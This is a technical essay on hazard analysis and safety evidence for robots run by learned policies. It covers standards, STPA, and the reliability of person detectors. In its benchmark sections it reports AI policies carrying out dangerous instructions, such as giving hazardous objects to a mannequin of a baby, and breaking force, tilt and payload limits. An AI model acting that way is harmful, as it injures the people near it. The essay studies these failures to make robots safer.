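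Unpredictability makes each test less informative. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that AI outputs can seem random even when the algorithm is deterministic. A shadow across the iron's handle changes the image the network receives, and nobody can predict whether the arm will still leave the iron alone. Some policies also involve actual randomness. π0, for example, starts computing each stretch of movement from random noise, so the same scene can lead to different movements.

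Finally, a remedy may stop working because of drift. Training data reflect the time and place of the recordings. If the shop switches to cordless irons, the unchanged policy may not recognise them. The integrator can add new recordings and retrain, but that risks disturbing the other trained remedies, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that updating software is a significant undertaking where functional safety is involved.

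The technical report recommends test data for every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis, including all reasonable variations. This is good advice for known hazards, but it can't make up for an incomplete analysis, because the scenarios come from that analysis. The report acknowledges this weakness and suggests testing the whole system in the real world to reveal hazards that the analysis missed.

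It applies these five problems to AI that is part of a safety function or can affect one. The problems are a serious obstacle when only the policy's good behaviour can prevent a hazard, but not when a separate scanner can prevent a collision.

### Restricting what the robot does

One option is to give the robot a narrower job, which makes nearly every step of the hazard analysis possible again. The repair shop could have it sort six kinds of part that arrive in a tray, and replace spoken requests with three buttons. The designer would then know the objects and the possible jobs, and the integrator could test a good share of the situations. The motor production line in Pohang worked much like this, with neural networks handling a few delicate steps inside a conventional program.

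Limits on what the robot handles also need to be enforced. A tray that fits only six kinds of part is a physical limit, and so is a gripper too weak to lift anything heavy. A handbook instruction telling technicians to put hot tools away first is only information for users, which ISO 12100 ranks last among risk reduction measures. Using a second neural network to reject unsuitable objects would bring back the problems of verifying learned behaviour.

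This makes the robot less flexible, and flexibility was the reason for buying it. A shop could compromise by starting with a small range of objects and widening it as evidence accumulates. ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows designers to describe the operating domain as a profile of real-world use, so the shop might photograph its benches for a month and begin with the most common harmless objects. It would still have to reassess the hazards each time it widened the range, and the rare objects would come last, though some of them may be the most dangerous.

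### Listing sources of energy instead of behaviours

Another approach is to list what could cause an injury, without trying to list everything the robot might do. Most machine injuries involve some form of energy, such as a moving arm, a raised load, compressed air, heat or electricity. A designer can often limit these without knowing the robot's task. In the truck comparison, ISO/TR 22100-5 bases the risk estimate largely on speed, mass, load and braking capability, none of which depends on the truck's destination.

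This can uncover a hazard that a list of movements might miss. Suppose the bench robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms and moves at 1 m/s. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², is 5 joules, or 7.5 joules when it carries the five-kilogram pump. If the arm lifts the pump one metre, the pump gains about 49 joules of potential energy, mgh. Dropping it therefore releases more than six times the kinetic energy of the moving arm and pump. The designer could keep heavy objects low or fit a gripper that holds on when the power fails, and neither remedy depends on why the robot picked up the pump.

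The objects on the bench have their own energy, though. A soldering iron, a lithium battery or a can of compressed gas can injure someone even while the arm is moving slowly and gently. The designer can list all the robot's own energy sources before it leaves the factory, but those on the bench change daily. Energy is also a poor measure of sharpness, since a knife can wound with a force that would be harmless from a padded arm. A cap on energy limits how severe an injury can be, but it provides no estimate of how often injuries will happen.

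An energy list provides most of what the analysis needs for the robot's own body, and the designer can enforce it with existing speed and force limits. To cover the objects the robot handles, the designer still has to restrict which ones it may encounter.

### Looking for unsafe control with STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis developed by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of component failures. As *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains, the analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then maps the controllers, which can be people, programs or AI agents, and the commands they give. The last step is to work out how each command could become unsafe and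 what might cause that.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the possibilities to check: a command may be missing, incorrect, mistimed or out of sequence, and it may last too long or stop too soon. For the bench robot, the command "open the gripper" is unsafe if given while the pump is above somebody's foot or before the pump is resting securely on the shelf. Not giving the command is unsafe when the gripper has closed on a finger. The analyst can find all three cases without a list of the jobs the robot might do.

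STPA can also reveal hazards that arise when every part works correctly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) contrasts this with older methods built around the failure of single components. Suppose the arm pauses while the policy computes its next movement, and the technician thinks the job is finished and reaches for the pump. No component has failed, but STPA would lead analysts to this hazard because they commonly ask what information operators receive and whether they understand what the system is doing. A light showing that a job is in progress might be enough to prevent the misunderstanding.

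The ISO 12100 process does not rule out STPA. A Bureau of Indian Standards guide to machinery risk assessment says that the choice of method matters less than a disciplined process that covers every element of risk.

However, whether STPA counts a command as unsafe depends on the context, and a short checklist can cover the ways a command can go wrong but not the contexts. The map of controllers also can't show the inner structure of a learned policy, because the analyst can't break the network into parts with separate purposes. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, propose a version for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They divide the mission into phases instead of dividing the network, and look for hazardous situations by experiment.

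They tried the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. After training it for 20 million steps, they tested how well it flew around a tree. In still air, it completed all 20 runs, but it came closer to the tree than the required minimum of 0.25 metres. A conventional test that counted only completed flights would have missed this. With a cluster of three trees, the success rate was 90 percent. With one tree, it was 95 percent in a wind of 4.5 m/s, 55 percent at 9 m/s and 40 percent at 18 m/s.

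Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles of fixed size and winds of up to 4.5 m/s. This is hard to accept, because one flight in 20 failed at that wind speed and the drone violated their own separation requirement even without wind. In response, they added training stages with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they leave the results for a later paper. They also acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding every way a loss might occur, and that real flights may reveal some that the simulation can't reproduce.

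The drone's mission is easy to divide into phases because it always runs from take-off through obstacle avoidance to landing. Clearing a bench also has phases, since the robot has to grip, carry and put down each object, so the method could probably structure the testing there. It would help the designer ask better questions about each phase and record how people and the robot might misunderstand each other. Somebody would still have to decide which objects, requests and positions to test.

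### Dealing with hazards that involve no fault

The hot iron in the bin resembles a problem that carmakers face with automated driving. ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without any fault in the equipment. They occur because the specification is incomplete or because the system can't cope with a particular situation, for example when a camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO/IEC TR 5469 cites ISO 21448 as an example of a standard with content related to AI. Established functional safety standards don't yet cover AI, and some forbid it.

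ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers remove or reduce the known hazards, and they search for unknown ones through simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. They continue until they have good evidence that the remaining risk, including from situations they haven't found, is acceptably low.

With this approach, the bench robot's designer could include the hot iron in the hazard analysis as a triggering condition, and the policy's inability to recognise heat as the shortcoming that makes the iron dangerous. The designer could then add a thermal camera or require technicians to switch the irons off. Developers using this approach accept that their first list of hazards will be incomplete, but they must keep looking for the ones they missed.

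To decide when to stop looking for hazards, assessors need to estimate how much they have missed. One simple method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose a shop supervises 1,000 requests to a robot arm, with nobody in reach, and records every hazardous situation. If 12 kinds of situation occurred exactly once, the chance that the next request produces a new kind is about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 percent. At 40 requests a day, the shop would at first discover a new kind of hazard about every two days, which would be a strong reason to continue the supervised trial.

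This estimate gives a spilled coffee the same weight as a stabbed hand. It also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones and that an observer notices every near miss. Past and future conditions may be more alike for cars, because many vehicles of the same model share similar roads and traffic rules. Records from a pump repair shop may be of little use in predicting which objects will be on a bakery's workbench. A robot maker could pool records from many sites, but before using them as evidence for a new customer's site, it would have to check what people there leave on their benches and what they ask the robot to do.

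## Which injuries can a learned robot cause that stops and distances do not prevent?

Stops, distances and force limits protect people from a robot's moving body, but a robot can also injure people through the objects it handles, sometimes long after it has put them down. For example, the bench robot could drop a hot soldering iron into a bin of paper towels without its arm coming near anyone. The fire would start after the gripper had let go, when stopping the arm could no longer prevent it.

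### Injuries from objects

The established protections help unevenly with such injuries:

| Injury | Stop | Separation distance | Contact force limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scald from a spilled hot drink | Little help; hard braking can cause the spill | Helps beyond splashing range | No help |
| Blow from a dropped or thrown load | Too late once the gripper has let go | Often helps | No help |
| Cut from a knife offered blade first | Little help, because the person reaches for the knife | Prevents the cut, but also the handover | Far too high for a blade |
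| Poisoning by gas from mixed cleaning products | Helps only before the robot pours | Little help once the gas spreads | No help |
| Blow from a box that falls off a shelf an hour later | No help | No help | No help |

A protective stop can make a scald more likely when the robot is carrying a hot drink. In the earlier distance example, the arm braked from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of about a third of gravity. Braking that hard tilts the surface of a liquid by about 19 degrees. In a mug eight centimetres wide, the coffee rises about 1.4 centimetres on the leading side, and sloshing can raise it further. If the mug has less room than that below the rim, the stop spills hot coffee towards the person whose approach triggered it.

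A thrown load can hit a worker even when the separation distance is correct for the arm, because that distance is calculated as if the load stops with the arm. Suppose the same arm is moving a carton towards a worker at a height of 1.5 metres and loses its grip just as the scanner detects the worker 1.05 metres away. The arm stops in time, but the carton keeps moving at 1 m/s while the worker walks on at 1.6 m/s. The carton hits the worker at thigh height after about 0.4 seconds.

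None of the three protections protects people from the box on the shelf. A 15-kilogram carton that falls 1.8 metres lands with about 265 joules of kinetic energy, over 50 times that of the bench robot's moving arm. When it falls, the robot that left it hanging over the edge may be in another aisle, with its scanner monitoring the floor there.

Machinery standards cover tools and loads, including a carton that flies off the palletiser's gripper. The palletiser's designer can also check that the finished stack is stable, because the cartons and the stacking pattern are known. For a robot that always serves coffee, a lid would solve most of the problem. These remedies require the designer to know the objects in advance, and the bench robot's designer doesn't know them. Whether the bench robot avoids such injuries therefore depends largely on what its policy has learned. Researchers began to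 measure this systematically in 2025 and 2026.

### When the movement is safe but the object is not

*HazardArena* tests whether a vision-language-action model can detect when a familiar movement has become dangerous. Its scenarios come in pairs that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. A robot that fails the dangerous task might just lack the skill, but lack of skill can't explain why it would complete the harmless version and refuse the dangerous one.

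The inventory has 51 dangerous scenarios: 11 electrical, 11 chemical, nine involving fire, and five each involving food, privacy, property and direct harm to people or animals. The robot moves something at a person in only three of them, by bringing a knife towards a baby, striking a baby with a tool or pushing a heavy tool at an adult. A separation stop could prevent those three, but it would not keep the robot from putting a fork in a power strip or disinfectant in a drinking mug when nobody was nearby. At least one entry is questionable because it lists pouring acid into water as dangerous. Chemists recommend that order, since adding water to acid can make the acid boil and spit.

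The researchers trained four models on 1,000 recordings of harmless tasks and tested them in simulation on ten of the pairs. They recorded whether the robot finished each task and whether it reached a "commit" point, where the harm was about to happen. The averages over the ten pairs were:

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed | Dangerous tasks reaching the commit point |
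|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The models completed dangerous tasks almost as often as harmless ones, and each became more dangerous as training made it more skilful. OpenVLA-OFT looks safest only because it rarely completed any task. The commit column also shows that many dangerous attempts failed because the robot gripped poorly or narrowly missed its target.

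A real arm running π0 behaved similarly. It completed 46 percent of harmless tasks and 39.6 percent of dangerous ones, including 82 of 100 attempts to hand a dangerous object to a soft mannequin representing a baby.

The researchers then added recordings of refusals, in which the arm approaches the objects and returns to its resting position. This simple change greatly cut dangerous completions on the real arm, to two in 500 trials (0.4 percent), without reducing success on the harmless tasks. But the refusals came from the same scenario templates as the tests, so the result is weak evidence about hazards that nobody thought to include. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that look and sound alike, where safety depends on who receives an object or exactly what it is.

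Refusal also helps only when the instruction itself is dangerous, as in "put the phone on the cooktop". With a harmless request such as "clear the bench", safety depends on how the robot carries it out.

### Completing a task and completing it safely

Developers usually score a policy by whether the objects end up in the right place, so a robot that knocks a salt shaker off the counter while shelving a bottle still gets full marks. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked the whole movement as well as the result in two widely used sets of simulated tasks, leaving the tasks and success criteria unchanged. They tested 24 policies, 18 on tabletop tasks and nine on kitchen tasks, with three tested on both.

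The rules cover eight kinds of event. The main limits are a contact force of 200 newtons, five millimetres of movement for an object the robot should have left alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for a held object that could spill. The other rules concern slipping grips, overloaded joints and the arm hitting itself. A rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

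On the tabletop tasks, 15 policies succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, yet each broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 percent of its attempts. In the kitchen, each policy broke a rule in 38 to 56 percent of its successful attempts. The most capable kitchen policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded in 81.9 percent of attempts but ranked sixth of nine for safety. Because it completed far more tasks than GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, it still had more safe successes (44 percent of attempts against 23), but it also had more unsafe ones.

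Some of the violations may be unavoidable. In one task, moving an item from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule, which suggests that the task or the rule needs changing. The totals also depend heavily on the force limit, though the policies' rankings change less. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 newtons lowers the average share of unsafe successes in the kitchen from 46 to 26 percent, and lowering it to 100 newtons raises the share to 71 percent.

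Whether a monitor could interrupt a violation depends partly on how long the violation lasts. Excessive forces typically lasted 0.05 seconds on the tabletop and 0.2 seconds in the kitchen, so a stop that takes 0.1 seconds to react would often come too late. Held objects in the kitchen typically stayed tilted too far for almost three seconds, which would give a monitor time to intervene if it could distinguish a full cup from an empty one.

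Fan and colleagues suggest that policies take unsafe routes because neither training nor scoring penalises them. Their experiment supports this. They retrained π0.5 on pairs of successful attempts to prefer the safe attempt over the unsafe one. On one set of tabletop tasks, the share of attempts that broke no rule rose from 85 to 90.8 percent, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent.

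Studying damage from heat and liquids requires a different simulator. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives every object a health score that falls when the robot hits, crushes, overheats or wets it. The paper includes 32 household tasks and tests GR00T, a vision-language-action model from the chip maker NVIDIA, on eight tasks or parts of tasks. GR00T opened a microwave door in 92 percent of attempts but did so without damage in only 4 percent. It turned on a stove in 88 percent of attempts, and without damage in 8 percent. The health scores cover objects and the robot, not people, and somebody has to set each object's fragility by hand.

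In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed simulated human hands holding objects in the robot's way. They trained eight vision-language-action models on nearly 20,000 collision-free demonstrations and tested them on 60 physical tasks. The best model, π0.5, completed 51 to 59 percent of the tasks that required it to avoid hands. Many of the failures were harmless because the arm hesitated or ran out of time. With unfamiliar objects and hand positions, though, 10 percent of attempts ended in a collision, compared with 12.7 percent when the model was trained on a tenth of the demonstrations. Two results can't establish a trend, but if each tenfold increase in data kept cutting collisions by the same proportion, reaching 1 percent would take nine or ten more tenfold increases.

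Another 15 tasks tested whether two other models, built for reasoning about scenes, would refuse dangerous instructions. RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80 percent of openly malicious instructions but only 20 percent of those with a hidden danger. RynnBrain refused 56 percent of the openly malicious instructions and 36 percent of those with a hidden danger.

Some dangers depend on the order of events. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) wrote rules such as "keep a stable grip until release" and "don't touch clean things after raw food until you have sanitised", and tested seven policies against them. They measured how often a rule was broken when it applied, much as engineers measure how often a safety function fails when it is needed. Across the policies, this rate was about 3 percent in short kitchen tasks and 7.5 percent in long ones. They also conclude that the most capable policies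 are often the least safe on complex tasks, but that finding rests on five policies and isn't statistically significant.

One of their rules requires a released object to settle. This rule comes closest to testing for the box on the shelf, but a box that overhangs the edge would pass if it lay still until the recording ended. Another rule requires an object going into a cabinet to be fully inside before the gripper opens, which would catch some of these cases. Checking where objects end up is more practical than simulating the next hour, but somebody still has to work out which resting places are dangerous.

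### Teaching a robot which actions are dangerous

Google DeepMind has tried to make robots avoid a wider range of dangers by giving them written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints that nobody can list in full, such as keeping soft toys off hot stoves. A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language, placed at the start of the instructions to the AI model that directs the robot. The model checks each proposed action against these rules.

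Sermanet and colleagues generated these rules from examples rather than having people write them. They started with photographs of real homes and offices. An AI model proposed a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The AI model then wrote harmless and harmful instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the harmful ones. Other examples came from hospital injury reports, including one about a woman standing on a chair to reach a closet shelf. The test set is called the ASIMOV benchmark.

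With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements matched people's in 84.3 percent of cases, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or no constitution. Automatically revising one generated constitution to handle exceptions raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. Even with the best constitution, about one judgement in six differed from people's, and the figure doesn't separate needless refusals from dangerous approvals. The judgements were also about whether an action is "desirable", which is a broader question than whether it would injure someone.

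The main advantage of a constitution is that people can read and change it. After a near miss with an overhanging box, warehouse staff could add a rule about shelf edges the same afternoon, without retraining the model. But the rule helps only if the model detects the edge, estimates the overhang correctly and applies the rule, and adding the rule doesn't make any of those steps more reliable.

The second version of the benchmark, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), tests some of these steps in three parts. In the first, models read a scenario and judge how likely and how severe an injury would be. In the second, they have to respect the limits of a particular robot, for instance by pointing only to objects it may lift when each arm can carry 10 kilograms. In the third, they watch a video and identify the last moment at which somebody could still have prevented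 the injury. Separation distances are based on that same moment for a moving arm, but this test applies the idea to accidents of any kind.

According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, every model tested broke the robot's limits at least 30 percent of the time when it had to combine them with physics and what it saw. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. All three are now more than a year old, so current models probably break the limits less often. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and in a test of human proximity. For a payload limit, though, a designer would do better to have the robot measure the weight in its gripper than to rely on even a much improved model.

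The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared with Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a test of how a robot's reasoning model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. Resolving uncertainty would be valuable at the repair bench, where a robot that can't tell whether an iron is hot could ask the technician.

Google DeepMind proposes using such reasoning alongside conventional protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines it with lower-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions, and the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. For the injuries in the table above, however, the physical safeguard is often missing, so protection has to come mostly from the semantic one.

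### From simulated violations to real injuries

None of these benchmarks compares its scores with injury records, so the scores can't show how many injuries a policy would cause. Most of the simulated scenes contain no people. Fan and colleagues took their 200-newton limit from the human contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 but applied it to contact with objects such as cupboards. They don't measure heat or distance from people, and they warn that the simulator smooths out short, hard impacts. They also use a 15-degree tilt limit instead of measuring spills, but at that angle a drink in a mug eight centimetres wide would spill only if it were filled to within about 1.1 centimetres of the rim.

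Trials on real robots suggest that simulation is good at revealing problems but less good at measuring how often they occur. In *HazardArena*, π0 completed the dangerous handover to a baby in 67 percent of simulated attempts and 82 percent of real ones. It pushed an object into a power socket in 44 percent of simulated attempts but only 25 percent of real ones. In 40 attempts on a small real arm, Fan and colleagues found that four of the 26 successes were unsafe. With so small a sample, the true share of unsafe successes could be anywhere from 6 to 34 percent.

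Safety improvements made in simulation can also carry over to a real robot. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on all the simulated demonstrations recorded without damage warnings, and another only on demonstrations with little damage. They ran both on a real arm that shelved a cereal box and poured water near a laptop. The first behaved unsafely in 15 of 20 trials and the second in three. Twenty trials are enough to show that the training helped, but too few to estimate how often the second policy would ruin a laptop in a year of use.

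Even a perfect simulator could not predict the number of injuries on its own, because that number also depends on how often dangerous situations arise and how often someone is in a position to get hurt. Suppose a robot receives 10,000 requests a year, and one in 1,000 would be dangerous to carry out. If it completed 39.6 percent of the dangerous requests, as the real arm did, it would complete about four a year. At 0.4 percent, the rate after refusal training, it would complete one every 25 years. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and only records from real workplaces could replace it.

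### Can training count as risk reduction?

A policy that completes a hundredth as many dangerous tasks makes harm less likely, but it is difficult to decide how much a designer may rely on such a policy.

One could try to express the refusal training as a performance level. The example above has one dangerous task every 25 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls within PL a, the lowest grade. If one request in 100 were dangerous instead of one in 1,000, the rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, too high for any grade. Two failures in 500 trials are also compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.4 percent, more than three times the observed rate. These figures apply only to the five kinds of task in the trials.

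Nobody can state how many failures per hour a trained policy will have, but the same is true of ordinary safety software, so this alone is not a fair reason to reject training. The hourly rates in ISO 13849-1 mainly describe hardware that wears out or breaks at random, while a programming error produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. For software, the standards instead rely on a controlled process of written specifications, reviews and tests. A policy's mistakes also recur under the same conditions, but there is no written specification to check them against, so a policy lacks the development record that supports safety software as well as the failure rate that supports a relay.

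A constitution is like a warning in a handbook, in that it lists what the model should avoid and works only if the model complies. ISO 12100 ranks handbook warnings last among ways to reduce risk. It doesn't classify instructions to a machine, but the same caution seems right until somebody shows that models follow instructions much more dependably than people do.

Designers can reasonably use training to reduce how often dangerous situations arise, but can rely on it alone only where the worst likely injury is slight. For more serious injuries, they need a safeguard that still works when the policy makes a mistake. For example, a raised lip keeps a box from sliding off a shelf, and a sheath covers a knife during a handover. If a cleaning robot has to use bleach, the owner can keep acidic cleaners in a locked cupboard that the robot can't open.

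## Can a learned detector of people be trusted to trigger the stop?

The laser scanner at the palletiser's pallet opening stops the arm for a worker, a forklift or a rolling bin, because it measures only whether something is inside its protective field. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams between two posts, likewise stops the machine when anything blocks a beam. Detecting people in camera images with a neural network is harder, because the network has to distinguish them from everything else in view, and if it misclassifies a worker as a pallet, the robot keeps moving.

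### Why some robots need to recognise people

Stopping for any object works well in a zone that is normally empty, such as the floor inside a fixed cell. A mobile robot's protective field moves with it, past shelves, pallets and other vehicles. A driverless truck can manage with a narrow field and clear aisles, but a robot that picks goods from shelves could not reach them if it stopped whenever anything came within a metre.

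The chip maker NVIDIA describes this problem in driverless forklifts that load lorry trailers. Their onboard sensors often mistake the cargo and the trailer's walls for obstacles, so the forklifts slow down sharply or stop.

Recognition can also help a fixed arm. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a network that monitors the floor around a robot arm in a hall where driverless vehicles also operate. The arm stops for a person but keeps working when a vehicle passes. A scanner would stop the arm for both, which reduces output but rules out the dangerous error of mistaking a person for a vehicle.

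Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, use networks that distinguish parts of the body, so the robot arm can move faster near a hand than near a head. This saves time, but a network that mistakes a head for a hand would let the arm move too fast near the part of the body that most needs protection.

Some weaknesses of a scanner can be fixed without a neural network. A 3D camera, such as the one in SICK's *High-tech integration made easy* (2023), guards a volume instead of a single plane, so it can detect people who lean over a scanner's beam. But a robot that has to reach into a shelf still needs some way to tell the shelf from a person.

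### Views blocked by the robot's own load

A robot can block the view of the sensors it carries. Suppose a humanoid has a camera in its chest, 1.2 metres above the floor, and holds a box 40 centimetres in front of the lens. If the box is 60 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres high, it hides an area three metres wide and 1.5 metres high at a distance of two metres from the camera. The camera would see only the lower legs of a person standing there, and somebody who walked straight towards the robot would stay hidden behind the box.

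A second sensor near the floor could detect the legs, and wall cameras could cover the area behind the box. But each added camera has blind spots, which change whenever the robot moves its arms. An integrator can find every gap in a fixed scanner's field by walking around it with a test rod. The same test can't find every gap in the cameras' view, because nobody knows in advance where a learned policy will put the arms when a person approaches.

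According to *Dependable Person Detection*, from Fraunhofer IKS, the German research institute where Kurzidem and colleagues work, AI detection can also degrade or fail completely when a person is partly hidden or in an unusual posture. Both are common in maintenance work, which accounted for most of the American robot deaths that Layne examined.

### Broken hardware and missed people

A detector can leave a worker unprotected because its hardware has failed or because it has missed the worker even though its hardware is sound. A performance level (PL) covers hardware failure. SICK lists its safety scanners at PL d, its light curtain at PL e and its 3D camera at PL c.

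These grades don't account for a neural network's mistakes in recognising people. Suppose the electronics of a camera system meet PL d, with fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, but its network misses one person in 10,000. If somebody comes within reach of the robot once an hour, the system misses a person every 10,000 hours on average, or 10⁻⁴ times per hour. That is at least 100 times the rate of dangerous hardware failures, and better electronics wouldn't reduce the number of people missed.

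Functional safety is easy to confuse with detection performance. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), a paper on farm robots, proposed that the required safety level doesn't directly apply to detection algorithms, because the rules concern functional safety rather than performance. Engineers would instead build a system to check that the sensor and the algorithm are working. Under that reading, a detector could pass every check and still miss a person kneeling in tall grass.

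### What the sensor standards cover

IEC 61496, the standard for light curtains, scanners and similar equipment, covers failures to detect people, within limits. It requires tests under typical indoor conditions, using objects that represent parts of an adult's body in shape and reflectivity. If a light curtain detects a rod 30 millimetres thick everywhere in its field, it will also detect a thicker object such as an arm. No test object can represent people in this way for a neural network, because the network responds to patterns in an image that nobody has fully described.

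IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, covers newer kinds of sensor, including those that classify objects. The IEC is now turning it into a full standard. According to the draft in IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), the general functional safety standards give too little guidance on whether a sensor will detect the specified object in certain conditions, and this can lead to an intolerable risk. Voting on the draft closed on 1 May 2026, and the Slovenian catalogue lists September 2027 as the expected publication date.

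The draft defines a "loss of detection capability" as a sensor's failure to detect something within the limits of use that its manufacturer has specified. It sets maximum rates for losses caused by the environment, and minimum probabilities that the sensor's decisions and measurements are correct. Nehrkorn and Glieden (2019), in *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D LiDAR*, give an example for a sensor in performance class B, which corresponds to PL b. With one demand an hour and a stated uncertainty of 40 millimetres, the probability that a measurement is within that uncertainty must exceed 1 − 10⁻⁵.

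That is less than one bad measurement in 100,000 hours, which matches the upper limit for dangerous hardware failures at PL b. If the requirement for class D, which corresponds to PL d, follows the same pattern, the sensor must give a wrong result in fewer than one in a million demands. Holding bad measurements to the same limit as hardware failures seems right, because a worker is equally unprotected whether the sensor misses them or a relay breaks.

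If a manufacturer specifies a detector only for standing people, a crouching technician is outside its "limits of use", so failing to detect one isn't a loss of detection capability under the definition. The integrator then has to keep crouching people away from the robot or protect them in some other way.

Outdoor safety scanners show how such limits work for conventional sensors. PresseBox's *New test basis for outdoor applications* reports that manufacturers long had no easy way to show that a safety scanner worked in fog, rain or snow, and that IEC TS 62998 became the basis for certifying SICK's outdoor model. According to SICK, that scanner filters out rain and snow, and stops the vehicle when fog cuts visibility below 50 metres. A network would need a similarly clear boundary between scenes where it works and those where it doesn't, but unfamiliar postures and clothing are much harder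 to measure than fog.

### Three million hours without a miss

One could try to prove a detector's reliability by running it for a long time. If dangerous misses occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ, that chance must be at most 5 percent, so λT must be at least −ln 0.05, or about 3. The upper limit for hardware failures at PL d is one per million hours. Showing that dangerous misses are below that rate would therefore take about three million hours of running without one.

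A single robot running day and night would need 342 years to accumulate the required hours. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would need seven and a half years. If the detector missed one person during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours. Strictly speaking, the count would start again whenever the developer retrained the network.

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a two-legged robot that works in warehouses and factories. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at its customers' sites. Even if no dangerous miss occurred, 65,000 hours could at best support a claim of at most about one per 22,000 hours, which is 46 times the target rate of one per million hours.

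In fact, those hours support much less, because Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that every Digit deployed so far has worked behind physical barriers. The barriers kept people away, so the hours hardly test whether the robot would detect someone beside it. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026 to work without barriers, also has new sensors, so experience with earlier models would have limited relevance anyway.

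Counting separate encounters with people is a better way to test a detector than counting hours, because a month of running in an empty aisle provides no evidence about its miss rate. A company could do this with robots that are still fenced off, by running the new detector without letting it control them and using an independent sensor to record every passer-by. With 20 passers-by an hour, 65,000 hours would provide 1.3 million encounters. If the detector missed none, the company could claim a miss rate below about one in 430,000.

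That claim would apply only to people like those who walked past, who are usually upright and a few metres away on the far side of a barrier. Someone working beside the robot may be bending down behind its load.

A detector's reliability should be measured per encounter with a person rather than per image, because errors in successive images can have the same cause. Suppose a network misses a person in 1 percent of images, and the robot stops unless the network misses the person in five images in a row. If the errors were independent, the robot would fail to stop once in ten billion sets of five images. But if one worker in 10,000 is in a posture that the network never recognises, the network will miss that worker in every image, and the robot will fail to stop for at least one worker in 10,000, however many images the camera takes.

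### Evidence that can take the place of hours

Developers cannot wait three million hours before selling a robot, so they need other kinds of evidence. Kurzidem and colleagues argue that developers cannot derive definite performance requirements for a detection network at the outset, because networks are most useful for things nobody can specify exactly, such as what makes something a human. They recommend repeated rounds of data collection, training, evaluation and correction until the evidence is sufficient. This is a sensible way to improve a detector, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

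A laser scanner may detect a person whom a camera misses against a dark background. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes that orchard robots detect pedestrians through several channels, using different sensors and more than one algorithm for each. One channel detects high-visibility vests in laser data, using an algorithm simple enough to run on a microcontroller. The paper advises against adding a laser-based neural network that works much like the one already analysing the camera images, because both could make the same mistake. If one channel detects a person within four metres and another finds no vest, the disagreement can itself trigger a stop.

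How much a second channel helps depends on how often both miss the same person. If each channel misses one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person one time in a million. If the second channel also misses 5 percent of the people the first misses, that rises to one in 20,000. Stopping when either channel detects a person also means stopping for false alarms from both, which can halt the robot too often for it to be useful.

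Channels can differ in method as well as in sensor. Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* describes a system that combines detection of whole objects, body parts, depth and motion across several cameras. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT AI-based person detection* pairs a network with hand-written rules. Such rules are useful alongside a network because engineers can check them in the ordinary way, whereas they can only test the network.

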